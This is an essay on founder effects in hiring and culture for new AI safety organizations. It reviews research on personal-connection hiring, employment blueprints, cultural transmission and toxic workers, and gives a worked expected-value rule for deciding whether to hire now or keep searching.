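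It mattered how founders knew the people they hired. According to the Strategic Management Society's *When and When Not to Hire Personal Connections for Your Startup*, a summary of the study from November 2024, firms did better when they hired founders' close former colleagues in the first three years. Firms that hired a founder's elementary school classmates did worse than firms that didn't. People who went to the same university as a founder but studied a different subject were more useful later, when they seemed to fill specialized or senior posts. Rocha suggests that work ties are more professional, while school ties include old friends who may not bring the skills a firm lacks.

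These are associations, and founders with impressive former colleagues may simply be better founders. The contrast between colleagues and schoolmates makes it less likely that familiarity alone explains the associations, but it also fits this alternative, since a good employment record gives a founder better colleagues to recruit without giving them better schoolmates.

The most relevant result on founder effects comes from Brymer and Rocha's (2024) *Affiliation-based Hiring in Startups and the Origins of Organizational Diversity*, which combined Danish records with surveys of founders in the United States and Britain. Founding teams with a common professional background recruited more from their former employers and schools. Firms soon gave up this practice, but the early hires still influenced the makeup of the later staff, and firms that had used it early had more uniform workforces as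 they matured.

This is closer to a real founder effect than anything in the studies of early deaths, because it traces to the founding team and outlasts the original practice. It is less clear that it outlasts the founders, who may still have been there and kept choosing people like themselves in other ways. A narrow industry could also explain both the founding team's common background and the uniform workforce.

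Black and Hasan's working paper suggests that hiring repeatedly from the same employers slows a firm's workforce growth. They used records of 941,403 Portuguese firms from 1994 to 2017 and counted a recruit as a "network" hire if the firm had taken someone else from the same previous employer within the last five years. Firms had higher sales and kept more of their staff in years when they made network hires than in their other years, but their workforces grew more slowly. In firms under five years old, sales rose less than in older firms and workforce growth slowed more, although staff retention improved more. The paper gives two figures for the overall gain in sales, 21 and 42 percent, so only the direction of the results is safe to use.

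The measure is also indirect. Two people from the same former employer may never have met, and both may have answered an advertisement. A firm that has just expanded quickly has staff from more previous employers, so its next recruit is more likely to count as a network hire. Its growth may then slow for unrelated reasons.

Black and Hasan found that the gain in sales was larger in firms with more creative jobs, a category that includes research and programming, but did not depend on the share of highly skilled workers. They infer that connections mainly help firms judge motivation, which is harder to see on a CV than skill. They did not measure motivation, so this is a guess, though it would help to explain why AI safety groups often prefer people already known in the field.

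A grant-funded nonprofit has little use for higher sales, but it needs to keep staff and be able to grow as much as a business does. The evidence is weaker for government units, because the Portuguese data exclude the public service and officials may have to advertise posts openly. Early staff can still encourage people they know to apply.

A high bar is harder to keep when a team hires from a narrow pool. The team that started at the 90th percentile needed about 187 interviews to make nine hires, while five colleagues from one laboratory might know only 40 candidates between them. Those 40 may be better than the average applicant, so the team might need fewer interviews, but it could still run out of candidates before filling its posts. It would then have to look beyond its own circle, leave posts empty or lower the bar.

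## How early staff pass on a culture

An organization's culture is the set of expectations that staff share about how to do their work. It includes the agreement about what counts as good work that a common hiring bar requires. Staff may also expect a junior researcher to tell the director when a result looks wrong, or colleagues to show each other drafts early. They rarely write these expectations down, and may notice them only when a newcomer breaks one.

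The expectations of early staff last only if later staff adopt and keep them. That depends on who applies, who is hired, what newcomers copy from their colleagues, and who leaves.

### Who joins and who leaves

The American psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that an organization's character comes mainly from the kind of people in it. He described a process of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organizations that seem to suit them, the organizations choose applicants who resemble current staff, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Over time the staff become more alike. Schneider argued that the process starts with the founders, whose goals and personalities determine the kind of organization that applicants are drawn to.

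The nonprofit whose early engineer insisted that a second person rerun every test attracts careful researchers who have heard about the rule. Interviewers like them, and people who find the reruns tedious take other jobs. Ten years later, everyone there supports the rule, although nobody has changed their mind about it.

The rule could also survive because newcomers copy their colleagues. Someone who has never thought about reruns does them because everyone else does, and a year later explains them to the next newcomer. Copying and sorting look the same from outside, but a culture that depends on sorting can shift as soon as the organization recruits from somewhere new. One that depends on copying can survive that change if there are enough experienced staff to copy. To find out which is happening, a director can ask recent hires how they worked in their previous jobs.

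In the Danish firms that Brymer and Rocha studied, early hiring habits led to more uniform workforces later, which fits the sorting explanation. But employment records show only where people came from, not whether they changed after they arrived.

### A model of cultural transmission

J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll modeled hiring, copying and leaving together in a computer simulation, *Keeping the Faith* (1991). Each simulated employee has a score for how fully they accept the organization's culture. The score changes as colleagues and managers influence them, and employees with low scores are more likely to leave. In the simulation, rapid growth and high turnover sometimes made the culture more stable, because the people who fit worst tended to leave and newcomers were easier to influence than long-serving employees.

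In a later version, Carroll and Harrison (2002), in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, let every employee influence every other, by amounts that depended partly on how similar the two were. A simple rule of this general kind, though not the exact rule from either simulation, is

new score of person i = Eᵢ + s × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (Eⱼ − Eᵢ)

Here Eᵢ is the person's present score and Eⱼ is a colleague's. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of the influence on person i that comes from colleague j, so the weights for each person add up to 1. The number s sets how quickly scores change. If s is 0.5, a person's score moves halfway towards the weighted average of their colleagues' scores.

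Suppose five original staff score 1, meaning that they fully accept their own way of working, and they hire five people who each score 0.5 on arrival. If everyone influences everyone else equally, the original staff lose as much as the newcomers gain, and the average for the ten settles at 0.75. The result is the same whether the newcomers arrive together or one a year, so under this rule slow growth does not protect the culture.

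The pace of hiring affects how much of the early staff's culture survives if newcomers adapt and established staff don't. Suppose five original staff score 1 for how closely they follow that culture, and five newcomers start at 0.5. Each newcomer moves halfway towards the average of everyone else during their first year and then stops changing. If the newcomers arrive together, they partly copy one another, and each ends the year at about 0.64. If they arrive one a year, they mostly copy experienced colleagues, and their scores average about 0.72. If all five original staff then resign, their remaining influence is the newcomers' average gain over 0.5, which is about 0.14 after fast growth and 0.22 after slow growth.

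A founder effect of this kind requires established staff to influence newcomers more than newcomers influence them. Carroll and Harrison's 2002 simulations are consistent with this. They compared influence assigned at random with influence that depended on the cohort in which people joined, and cohort-based influence made the culture more stable. Higher turnover strengthened the network of influence under the cohort-based rule. However, these results follow from the simulations' assumptions and can't show how strongly real employees influence one another.

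### Two laboratory tests

Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested whether a group would keep a habit after everyone who started it had gone. Their 1961 experiment, *The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition through several generations of a laboratory microculture*, used an optical illusion in which a small fixed light seems to move in a completely dark room. People who judged the movement without outside influence estimated it at about 4 inches on average.

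Jacobs and Campbell placed participants in small groups with confederates, people secretly working for the experimenters, who claimed to see the light move about 15 or 16 inches. After each round of 30 judgments, a new participant replaced one member. The confederates left first, so eventually the group consisted entirely of genuine participants.

Participants who had never met a confederate still gave higher estimates than people who had judged the light without any influence. Traces of the invented norm remained for four or five generations after the last confederate left, but each generation's estimates moved closer to the ordinary one until the difference disappeared.

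The experiment meets the conditions for a founder effect more cleanly than any company could, because the experimenters knew who had introduced the norm, removed those people, and had a comparison group without it. The experiment also shows that a few people can start a false belief that their successors pass on in good faith. But the participants were strangers who spent a short time together and had nothing to gain from the norm. An organization can reinforce a habit through training, promotion and written rules, and its staff may keep the habit because it works. The speed of the decay in the laboratory therefore doesn't predict how long a workplace habit will last.

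Roberto Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) examined growth instead of departures. Participants played a game in which each person privately chose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone's earnings rose with the lowest number anyone chose, but those who chose a higher number earned less than those who chose the lowest. The group earned the most if everyone chose 7. Anyone who doubted the others was safer choosing a low number, and a single cautious player could reduce the others' earnings.

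Pairs usually manage to keep choosing high numbers, while groups that start with twelve players tend to fall to the lowest. Weber therefore started with pairs and gradually added players until there were twelve. When entrants had seen the group's earlier choices, some groups kept choosing higher numbers at full size, unlike groups that started with twelve. Groups that grew without showing entrants this history did not keep the benefit.

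A young research group may face a similar problem. One careless analysis can discredit a joint report, so thorough checking is worthwhile only if everyone does it. A new researcher who expects colleagues to be careless therefore has less reason to be careful. Weber's result suggests that newcomers should see how the group has actually behaved, for example by reading the reviews of past projects. His experiment doesn't directly test a founder effect, because the original pair stayed in the group throughout. His players also couldn't talk to each other, whereas colleagues can explain what they expect.

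### Employment blueprints in Silicon Valley

The best-known field evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of 173 young technology firms in Silicon Valley. Researchers first visited them in 1994 and 1995, when the typical firm was about six years old. Every firm had at least ten employees, so the study left out firms that failed before reaching that size.

The researchers asked a founder of each firm whether they had had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same about the present. Burton (2001), in *The Company They Keep*, explains that the answers differed in three main ways:

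- **Attachment.** Founders expected staff to stay because of an emotional bond with the company, interesting work, or money.
- **Selection.** They looked for skills that the firm needed immediately, long-term potential, or a fit with the firm's values.
- **Control.** They relied on peers and culture, professional training, formal procedures, or their own direct supervision.

An employment blueprint is a founder's combination of these choices. There are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 possible combinations, but 88 of the 154 firms the researchers could classify used one of only five. Almost all the others matched at least one of the five on all but one choice.

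In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) compared the founders' answers with those of the current chief executives. The counts below come from the percentages in the two works and include only firms that matched a blueprint exactly at founding.

| Blueprint | What keeps staff | How the firm selects them | What controls their work | Firms at founding | Firms that still had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
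| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers and culture | 50 | 26 |
| Star | Interesting work | Potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Emotional bond | Fit with values | Peers and culture | 11 | 6 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 6 | 3 |

The star blueprint is the one most familiar from academic science. In medical technology and research firms, 42 percent of founders had it in mind, compared with under 2 percent in other industries. An AI safety nonprofit that recruits from universities may start with something similar. However, the Stanford project did not cover nonprofits, and Baron and colleagues did not claim that their five blueprints apply elsewhere.

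Engineering was the usual choice in Silicon Valley, but its share is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers counted founders' ambiguous answers as engineering.

### How much of a blueprint lasts

Just over half of the 88 firms still had their original blueprint when the researchers visited. Baron and colleagues describe commitment and bureaucracy as the most persistent blueprints. Their case for commitment is stronger if firms that nearly matched a blueprint are included, because 15 of 21 commitment firms kept theirs by that count. None of the 21 became a bureaucracy, while about a quarter of engineering firms did. The other differences between blueprints depend on a handful of companies.

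The evidence for a founder effect depends more on what happened after founders gave up control. Among firms that supplied data on staff departures, 44 percent still had a founder as chief executive. Of those, 57 percent had kept all three parts of the founder's blueprint, compared with 23 percent of firms run by someone else. Some of that 23 percent must be coincidence, because a new chief executive who picked the most popular blueprint would often match the founder's. On this evidence, founders' ideas about employment often persist because the founders are still there to apply them.

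Founders seem to influence how a firm works for longer than they influence what people say about its blueprint. In an earlier study, the researchers measured the share of each firm's workforce in managerial and administrative jobs. The founder's original blueprint helped predict this share years later, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. A chief executive may announce a new approach but still work with the management layers, or lack of them, that grew out of the old one.

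This also reduces the worry that founders' memories of their plans had shifted to fit later events. If people were fitting their stories to the present, the current chief executive's account should have matched the present firm better than the founder's did.

The same study also offers a rare sign that the makeup of a first workforce, and not just its founders, is linked to an organization's later structure. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Building the iron cage*, firms with 25 percent more women among their initial staff later had only about 80 percent as much management. The researchers had not predicted a direction for this result because existing theories conflicted. They controlled for industry, but the link may not be causal, since a firm's line of work could affect both whom it hires first and how many managers it needs.

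Written rules and routines can preserve a founder's blueprint without relying on memory. One founder in the Stanford project, who had worked at large technology companies, wrote an employee handbook as her first task as chief executive. In the first year she also introduced written performance reviews and regular company-wide meetings, although the firm was still too small to need many of her systems. An interviewer noted that few people left. A later director could change such rules, but would first have to notice them and decide they were wrong.

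### What happened when the blueprint changed

If a blueprint has become part of what employees think they signed up for, changing it should make some of them leave. Baron and colleagues collected annual turnover figures from 101 of the firms and found that, on average, about 13 percent of employees left each year. At that rate, 57 percent of an original group would remain after four years, compared with 30 percent if 26 percent left each year. Higher turnover therefore leaves newcomers with fewer of the original employees to copy.

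Firms that had changed their blueprint lost more staff. Baron and colleagues estimated that a firm with changes in all three parts had turnover 3.9 percentage points higher than a firm with none, but this figure seems to be an arithmetical slip. They analysed the square root of turnover, and then squared the difference between two roots instead of squaring each root first. Their equation gives

- no change: 2.594² = 6.7
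- change in all three parts: (2.594 + 3 × 0.660)² = 20.9

The gap is about 14 percentage points, much larger than the effect the paper reports. These values are not adjusted for the firms' age, size or industry, but the association remained, with nearly the same coefficient, after the researchers controlled for such differences.

Turnover was especially high when firms gave up the commitment or star blueprint for an unusual combination, or moved towards bureaucracy or autocracy. Baron and colleagues suggest that star and commitment founders make the strongest implicit promises to early employees, whom they often know personally. However, the detailed comparisons are fragile. For example, the very high turnover after a move from star to bureaucracy comes from one firm.

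Replacing the chief executive had no clear effect on turnover once the researchers accounted for the change of blueprint. Staff seem to have reacted more to new terms of employment than to a new chief executive. Turnover may have been higher when the original chief executive changed the blueprint and stayed, perhaps because employees had heard the old promises from the same person, but this result was not statistically significant.

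Long-serving employees appear to have left in the largest numbers. The researchers did not know the names or start dates of those who left, so they inferred this from the staff who remained. For each part of the blueprint that had changed, the share of employees with five or more years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5.1 points higher. The figures fit less well with the other possibility the researchers had considered, that recent recruits would leave after finding that the firm no longer matched its reputation.

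A change of blueprint and the departures that accompany it would both weaken a founder effect. The change replaces what early staff established, and the departures remove the people who could have passed it on informally. Their unwritten knowledge may leave with them. Choi and colleagues think young firms lose this kind of organization capital when an early employee dies. Among the 54 firms with enough data, higher turnover was also followed by slower revenue growth.

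### Did the change do the damage?

In a follow-up to the project, firms that changed the founder's blueprint were three times more likely to fail than those that kept it, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Rigoglioso, 2007). Bringing in a new chief executive alone did not significantly raise the risk.

The threefold figure does not show that changing a blueprint causes firms to fail. Hannan told Rigoglioso that firms often changed how they managed employees to cut costs, and interviews with founders and chief executives suggested that some did so under pressure from investors during a financial crisis. A firm that is running out of money may impose tighter controls and then fail for lack of money. The figure also does not show how many firms failed, since a rise from 2 percent to 6 percent and one from 20 percent to 60 percent are both threefold.

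Baron and colleagues faced the same difficulty with turnover, because they did not know when each firm had changed its blueprint. High turnover could have prompted the change. They offer several reasons to doubt this:

- In interviews, people often described a change of culture as divisive. The researchers found nobody who said that the firm had changed its culture because too many staff were leaving.
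- Some of the changes would have been strange remedies. A firm that wanted to keep its staff would hardly adopt autocracy, which had the highest turnover of the five blueprints.
- The association remained when they took account of large job cuts, financial or legal trouble, and changes of business strategy.

The first two reasons are only suggestive, because executives may misdescribe their own motives and desperate firms do choose bad remedies. The third is stronger but depends on what founders chose to mention. In the Stanford project, unlike the studies of early deaths, no chance event changed some firms' blueprints. The project is fairly good evidence that changing the terms on which people joined drives some of them away, but much weaker evidence that this causes organizations to fail.

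The effect on turnover was probably larger because skilled staff in Silicon Valley could easily find another job nearby, and many expected to make money from shares by joining a newer firm. AI safety researchers may also have other offers, but a nonprofit has no shares to give them, and people who join for the mission may put up with more change as long as the mission stays the same. For them, a change of mission could be more disruptive than a change in how managers supervise their work.

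In a government unit, the parent department already sets most of the formal rules, so the founders mostly decide what attracts people and how much day-to-day professional freedom they have. Founders might promise researchers the independence of a university, only for the department to tighten its procedures later. The closest case in the Stanford study is the single firm that moved from the star model to the bureaucracy model. That case is a reason to describe the department's rules honestly to the first recruits, but one firm is not enough to predict how many would leave.

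### Jobs that keep the shape of their first holder

The first person to hold a post in a new organization often decides what it involves, and colleagues come to expect the same from whoever follows. Burton and Christine Beckman called this a position imprint in *Leaving a Legacy* (2007), which used data from the Stanford project to study people who took over senior posts in young firms.

Burton and Beckman found that successors tended to leave a post sooner when its first holder had come to it with an unusual background for that kind of work, and to stay longer when their own experience resembled the first holder's. This is close to a founder effect in the strict sense, because the first holder's background affects a different person after the first holder has left.

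A hypothetical nonprofit hires a former physicist as its first research-operations manager, to handle practical matters such as budgets, computing accounts and travel. She also edits draft papers and finds errors in the statistics, and within a year the researchers assume this is part of the job. When she leaves, the nonprofit advertises for a research-operations manager and hires an experienced administrator. He runs the budget better than she did, but the researchers are disappointed that he doesn't comment on their drafts. He can't see why they expect it, and he resigns after eight months.

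Neither person was a poor hire. The nonprofit had two jobs under one title and advertised only one of them. It could have avoided the problem by asking the physicist, before she left, to list what she did in a typical month, and then deciding which of those tasks to pass on. Someone considering becoming the second person in a role can ask who did the job before and which parts of it nobody wrote down.

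The evidence comes from executives in technology companies, so it may apply less strongly to junior posts. Government posts usually have a grade and a formal job description before anyone fills them, which should leave the first holder less room to define the job. A post that is new to the department, such as its first job testing AI models for dangerous abilities, probably leaves more room.

### When a lasting culture does harm

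These processes don't favour good habits over bad ones. Jacobs and Campbell's participants, for example, passed on a wrong answer about a stationary light. Sorting can make a bad habit harder to correct, because the people most likely to object to it don't apply or soon leave. Schneider warned that an organization whose staff become too alike may fail to adapt when its circumstances change.

A good habit can also become a bad one. Rerunning every test may be sensible when a group publishes two reports a year. If AI companies later give the group only a week to test each model before release, a group that still reruns every test could finish only half of them and miss the model's most dangerous ability. The staff might still defend the rule as part of who they are.

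Changing the culture can also drive staff to leave, as the turnover in Silicon Valley suggests. Baron and colleagues conclude that an organization may sometimes be better off keeping a second-best blueprint than switching repeatedly between better ones. That argument is strongest for changes to the basic terms on which people joined. It is not a reason to keep an outdated testing rule, which a director can usually change without breaking a promise to anyone.

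Growing slowly gives newcomers time to learn a good culture, but it has drawbacks. A nonprofit of five that adds one person every three months takes nearly four years to reach twenty, and its first grant may end before then. A government unit may lose money it doesn't spend within the budget year. Both would also have fewer people working on the problem while the AI systems they study continue to improve.

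An organization can get some of the benefit of hiring slowly, without the delay, by changing whom newcomers copy. In the earlier example, five people who join together end their first year with an average score of 0.64, compared with 0.72 if they join one a year. If they join together but learn only from the original staff, they all reach 0.75. The organization would have to pair each newcomer with an experienced colleague, who would have less time for their own work that year.

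## Weighing a bad early hire against an empty post

If early staff can influence an organization for years, a founder has a reason to wait for the right person. But while the founder waits, nobody does the work. The better choice depends on how likely the current candidate is to be a poor fit, how much harm a poor fit would do, and how long it would take to find someone better.

### Three kinds of bad hire

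People use "bad hire" for at least three different problems:

- **Too weak for the job.** A researcher can't design a sound experiment, so colleagues have to redo the work.
- **Able but harmful to colleagues.** An engineer writes excellent code but bullies junior staff or hides failed tests.
- **Able but suited to a different stage.** An operations manager improvises well for a team of five but dislikes the budgets and procedures that a staff of forty needs.

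A weak employee mainly takes up other people's time. *The True Cost of a Bad Hire and How to Avoid It*, a guide from the recruiting software company 100Hires, cites a 2012 survey in which finance chiefs estimated that managers spend 17 percent of their time on poor performers. That figure is a guess, and the staffing firm that ran the survey profits from worries about bad hires. If managers compare applicants with current staff, a weak employee also lowers the standard for later hires.

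Someone who wouldn't suit a later stage may still be an excellent first hire, but it is a mistake to promise them that the job will stay the same. Ewens and Marx found that startups seemed to do better after replacing a founder, which is consistent with the idea that a person who is right for starting a company can be wrong for running a larger one.

Most of the research concerns people who harm their colleagues.

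### The cost of a "toxic" worker

Housman and Minor (2015), in *Toxic Workers*, estimated that an employer saves $12,489 by avoiding a "toxic" worker, compared with a gain of $5,303 from replacing an average worker with one in the top 1 percent for productivity.

Housman and Minor got their data from a company that supplies job tests to large employers. The data covered 58,542 hourly, front-line workers at 11 firms, many of which handled customer service or sales for other businesses. They counted a worker as toxic if the employer fired them for an egregious violation of company policy, such as sexual harassment, violence or fraud. About 4.5 percent of the workers met this definition, which leaves out people whose misconduct nobody discovered and those who make their coworkers miserable without breaking a rule.

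The two dollar amounts measure different things. The $12,489 is the cost of replacing workers who leave because of a toxic colleague. It excludes lawsuits, fines, low morale and the slow start of the replacements, so Housman and Minor think it is probably too low. The $5,303 is the cost of getting the top performers' extra output from ordinary workers at average pay. They call this an upper limit because very productive people often earn more.

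Neither amount applies well to a research team. A fast customer-service worker saves the employer some hours of ordinary labour, but an organization can't always replace an exceptional researcher's idea by paying average researchers to work longer, so the benefit of a star could be much larger in research. A harmful colleague could also do more damage, because a team of four loses a quarter of its staff when one person leaves. The study also can't show whether toxic workers have lasting effects, since most of the workers stayed for less than a year.

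The comparison also assumes that an employer knows in advance which kind of worker it is hiring, when it has only probabilities. At the average rate of 4.5 percent, the expected turnover cost per applicant hired is about $560 (0.045 × $12,489).

Housman and Minor seem to overstate the cost of hiring overconfident applicants. They found that applicants who overrated their computer skills worked faster but were more likely to be fired for misconduct. They estimated that one standard deviation of extra confidence saved $122 in wages but added $1,327 in expected turnover costs, and concluded that employers should avoid such applicants. In their model, that much extra confidence raises the chance of a toxic dismissal from 4.5 percent to about 5 percent, a relative increase of 10.6 percent. They appear to have multiplied the $12,489 turnover cost of a toxic worker by 10.6 percent instead of by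 the half-point rise. The corrected cost is about $60, less than the $122 saved. On these figures, an employer should slightly prefer the confident applicant, unless the costs Housman and Minor left out are large.

### Whether misconduct spreads

Housman and Minor also found that people with more toxic colleagues were more likely to become toxic themselves. They report that one standard deviation of extra exposure raised the risk by 46 percent, but this figure has a similar problem. The coefficient in their model is 2.518 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the correct calculation is

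e^(2.518 × 0.04) = 1.11

which is an increase of about 11 percent. They seem to have calculated (e^2.518 − 1) × 0.04 = 0.46 instead. In a second model, which compared workers within the same workgroup, the same amount of exposure roughly doubled the risk. The true size is therefore quite uncertain. Some of the association may also come from employers who catch several people in one fraud and fire them together, even if none of them corrupted the others.

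Mergers between financial advice firms provide better evidence. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, studied 483 of them. When two firms with branches in the same city merge, their advisers there become colleagues without having chosen each other. Suppose a merger brings new colleagues to a firm's Boston and Chicago branches, and some of the newcomers in Boston have a record of misconduct but none in Chicago do. The researchers asked whether the firm's original advisers in Boston then behaved worse than those in Chicago. Both groups had worked for the same firm and went through the same merger, so the firm's general policies can't explain a difference between them.

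Advisers whose new colleagues had an above-average rate of misconduct were 38 percent more likely to commit misconduct over the next three years. Only 1.8 percent of all advisers did, so the increase was about 0.7 of a percentage point. When the researchers assigned advisers to branches at random 5,000 times, they never got an effect as large as the real one. The result also held when they left out supervisors, so it doesn't seem to come from lax managers.

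Dimmock and Gerken (2018) give a nearly identical increase of 37 percent in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, their article on the version published in 2018. They add that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases on average through its influence on colleagues. They counted a customer complaint as misconduct only if the adviser paid at least $10,000 to settle it or lost in arbitration.

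Good employees seem to influence bad colleagues less than the reverse. William Gerken told Marketplace in *How one shady employee can poison the workplace* (2018) that he and his co-authors saw little improvement when a bad employee joined a good environment. A founder should not hire someone with a record of dishonesty in the hope that honest colleagues will reform them.

The merger study also found weak evidence that advisers from the larger branch influenced those from the smaller branch more than the reverse. In a new organization, recruits usually join an established group one at a time, so a dishonest early employee could influence each of them in turn. But the researchers didn't test whether misconduct continued after the people who introduced it had left, so they haven't shown a founder effect.

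Dishonesty probably spreads among researchers too, but at a different rate. Financial advisers can earn commissions by misleading clients who find it hard to judge their advice. A researcher who drops an inconvenient result has different motives, and colleagues who rerun the analysis may catch it.

Ordinary unpleasantness may also damage a small team. *Rotten to the core* (University of Washington, 2007) reports that, among about 50 manufacturing teams, those with a disagreeable or irresponsible member had more conflict, worse communication and poorer performance. This is only an association, and working in a badly run team can make people disagreeable.

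### The claim that a bad hire costs 30 percent of first-year pay

Hiring guides often say that a bad hire costs 30 percent of the employee's first-year earnings, and they usually credit the figure to the US Department of Labor. HR Exchange Network's *What's the Real Cost of a Bad Hire?* calls this the most common figure and dates it to 2003, and LibreTexts' *Why It Matters*, a chapter in an open textbook, repeats it as fact. 100Hires looked for a Department of Labor publication with the figure and could not find one.

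The claim about bad hires may have started as an estimate of turnover costs. An undated list of such costs from CharTec credits the department with saying that replacing a new hire costs a third of their annual salary, and credits the American Management Association with a figure of 30 percent. The department also published a worksheet for calculating turnover costs, which AviationPros' *Employee Turnover* (2007) reprinted. Someone could have merged these into a claim about bad hires, but there is no proof. Other figures have since been credited to the department, including a cost of up to $240,000 in American Society of Employers' *What is the Real Cost of A Bad Hire?*

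The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reviewed 30 case studies and found that businesses spend about a fifth of a worker's annual salary to replace them. *Improving U.S. labor standards and the quality of jobs*, a later review from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, gives an average of 40 percent. The 30 percent figure falls between the two, which may be why it sounds plausible. But these reviews measure what it costs when any employee leaves, including a good one, and not the harm a bad employee does before leaving.

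The 30 percent claim therefore has no known study behind it, and a small research team shouldn't use it. The harm from a bad hire is also unlikely to depend only on pay. A junior analyst who fabricates data could ruin a nonprofit's reputation, while a well-paid researcher who leaves by agreement after a month might do little harm.

### A rule for deciding

A founder can compare hiring the present candidate with continuing to search. The founder should hire if

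p × V − (1 − p) × C > W

Here p is the probability that the candidate is a good fit, V is the value of a good fit, C is the cost of a bad one, and W is what the founder expects to gain by waiting.

Suppose a four-person nonprofit has money to employ a fifth researcher for 24 months. The numbers here are invented, and the unit is one month of a good researcher's work.

- The present candidate has a 60 percent chance of being a good fit. A good fit would do 24 months of work, so V is 24.
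- A bad fit would do nothing useful and would take up a quarter of each colleague's time, so the team would lose one month of work for every month they stayed. The nonprofit would need six months to notice the problem and dismiss them, so C is 6. It would then leave the post empty.
- If the nonprofit turns this candidate down, it will take six months to find another, who will have an 80 percent chance of being a good fit.

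The expected values are

- hire now: 0.6 × 24 − 0.4 × 6 = 12.0
- wait: 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 6 = 13.2

Waiting is slightly better. The next table shows what happens if the search or the dismissal takes a different amount of time.

| Expected months of useful work | Dismissal takes 2 months | Dismissal takes 6 months | Dismissal takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire now | 13.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Wait 3 months | 16.4 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
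| Wait 6 months | 14.0 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| Wait 9 months | 11.6 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Wait 12 months | 9.2 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

In this example, the length of the search matters more than the ease of dismissal. If dismissal takes six months, it is worth waiting up to seven and a half months. This limit falls to six and a half months if dismissal takes two months, and rises to nine if it takes twelve, as it might in a government unit with strong job protection.

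Ease of dismissal matters much more if the nonprofit can fill the post again. Suppose it can replace one failed hire, each search takes six months, and the replacement also has an 80 percent chance of being a good fit. If dismissal takes two months, hiring now is better, worth 18.6 months of work compared with 15.5 for waiting. If dismissal takes twelve months, waiting is better, worth 12.0 months compared with 11.0 for hiring now.

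The kind of bad hire matters too. Suppose a bad fit also drives out one of the four existing staff, and the nonprofit needs a year to replace that person. If dismissing the bad hire takes six months and the nonprofit doesn't search again, C rises from 6 to 18. Hiring now is then worth 7.2 months, compared with 10.8 for waiting six months, and the nonprofit should be willing to wait up to ten and a half months. Someone who does excellent work for a year and then needs to hand over to a different sort of person is a much smaller problem. They would contribute 12 months of work, half of what a lasting good fit would contribute.

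The rule can also give the lowest probability at which a founder should hire:

p > (W + C) ÷ (V + C)

In the original example, the minimum is (13.2 + 6) ÷ (24 + 6), or 64 percent. The choice is close to a tie, because the candidate's chance was 60 percent and no founder can judge a person precisely enough to be sure of a four-point difference. If the nonprofit had no prospect of finding anyone else, W would be 0 and the minimum would fall to 20 percent.

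One figure suggests that a 60 percent chance of success is not absurdly low. 100Hires cites a study by the training company Leadership IQ in which 46 percent of new hires failed within 18 months, though the study defined failure broadly, including anyone whose manager would not hire them again.

The example ignores the salary saved by waiting, which a nonprofit can use to employ the later recruit for longer if its funder lets it keep the money. It also stops after 24 months, while a founder effect could last much longer. Accounting for either could change the answer. A founder who adds lasting harm to C should also add lasting benefit to V, because a good early hire can set habits too.

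### How better selection changes the odds

A founder can also improve p by choosing more carefully. Psychologists measure how well a selection method works by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the method is no better than chance, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

100Hires reports estimates from Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens's 2022 review of selection research. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers against criteria they set beforehand. In a work sample, candidates do a task like the ones they would do in the job.

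The last column of the table converts these estimates into rough probabilities, assuming that half of all applicants would be a good fit, that scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and that the chosen candidate scored one standard deviation above average (better than about 84 percent of applicants).

| Method | Validity | Chance that the chosen candidate is a good fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 58% |
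| Work sample | 0.33 | 64% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 68% |

In the nonprofit's case, the minimum was 64 percent. A candidate would meet it by doing well in a structured interview, but not by doing equally well in an informal conversation. Since V + C is 30, each extra 10 percentage points is worth three months of work, which easily justifies a few days of writing questions and agreeing how to score them.

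A team can use both a structured interview and a work sample. If the two measured completely different qualities, their combined validity would be √(0.42² + 0.33²), or about 0.53, and the chance of a good fit would rise to 74 percent. In practice they overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

These validity estimates are averages across many kinds of jobs, and a badly written interview could do much worse. They also depend on a statistical correction, because employers see only the performance of people they hire. Sackett and colleagues think earlier reviews corrected too much, and some other researchers have replied that Sackett and colleagues correct too little. Structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones by a large enough margin that a founder can act on the difference without settling this argument.

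A paid trial, in which a candidate works with the team for a few days or weeks, is a longer work sample. It can show how the person takes criticism and whether colleagues can rely on them, which a two-hour task may not. But research on the validity of work samples doesn't measure how well paid trials work. Trials also exclude people who can't take leave from their current job. Candidates are likely to be on their best behaviour, so a short trial is better at finding weak researchers than at finding people who mistreat colleagues once they feel secure.

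Asking candidates directly about their honesty may not help. In Housman and Minor's data, applicants who said rules are made to be followed were about 25 percent more likely to be fired for breaking them than those who said it is sometimes necessary to break rules. The researchers suggest that some applicants gave the answer they thought the employer wanted.

Past behaviour is more informative. Dimmock and colleagues found that 15 percent of advisers with recent misconduct on their record committed more in the three years after a merger, compared with under 2 percent of the others. Most researchers have no public misconduct record, so a founder has to ask people who worked with the candidate. Asking about particular events, such as what the candidate did when someone found an error in their work, is better than asking for a general opinion. Former junior colleagues may know things that a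 former manager never saw.

The founder can't reliably tell from any of these methods whether someone will suit a later stage. To find out, the founder needs to describe how the job is likely to change and ask whether the candidate would still want it.

### Deciding whether to become an early employee

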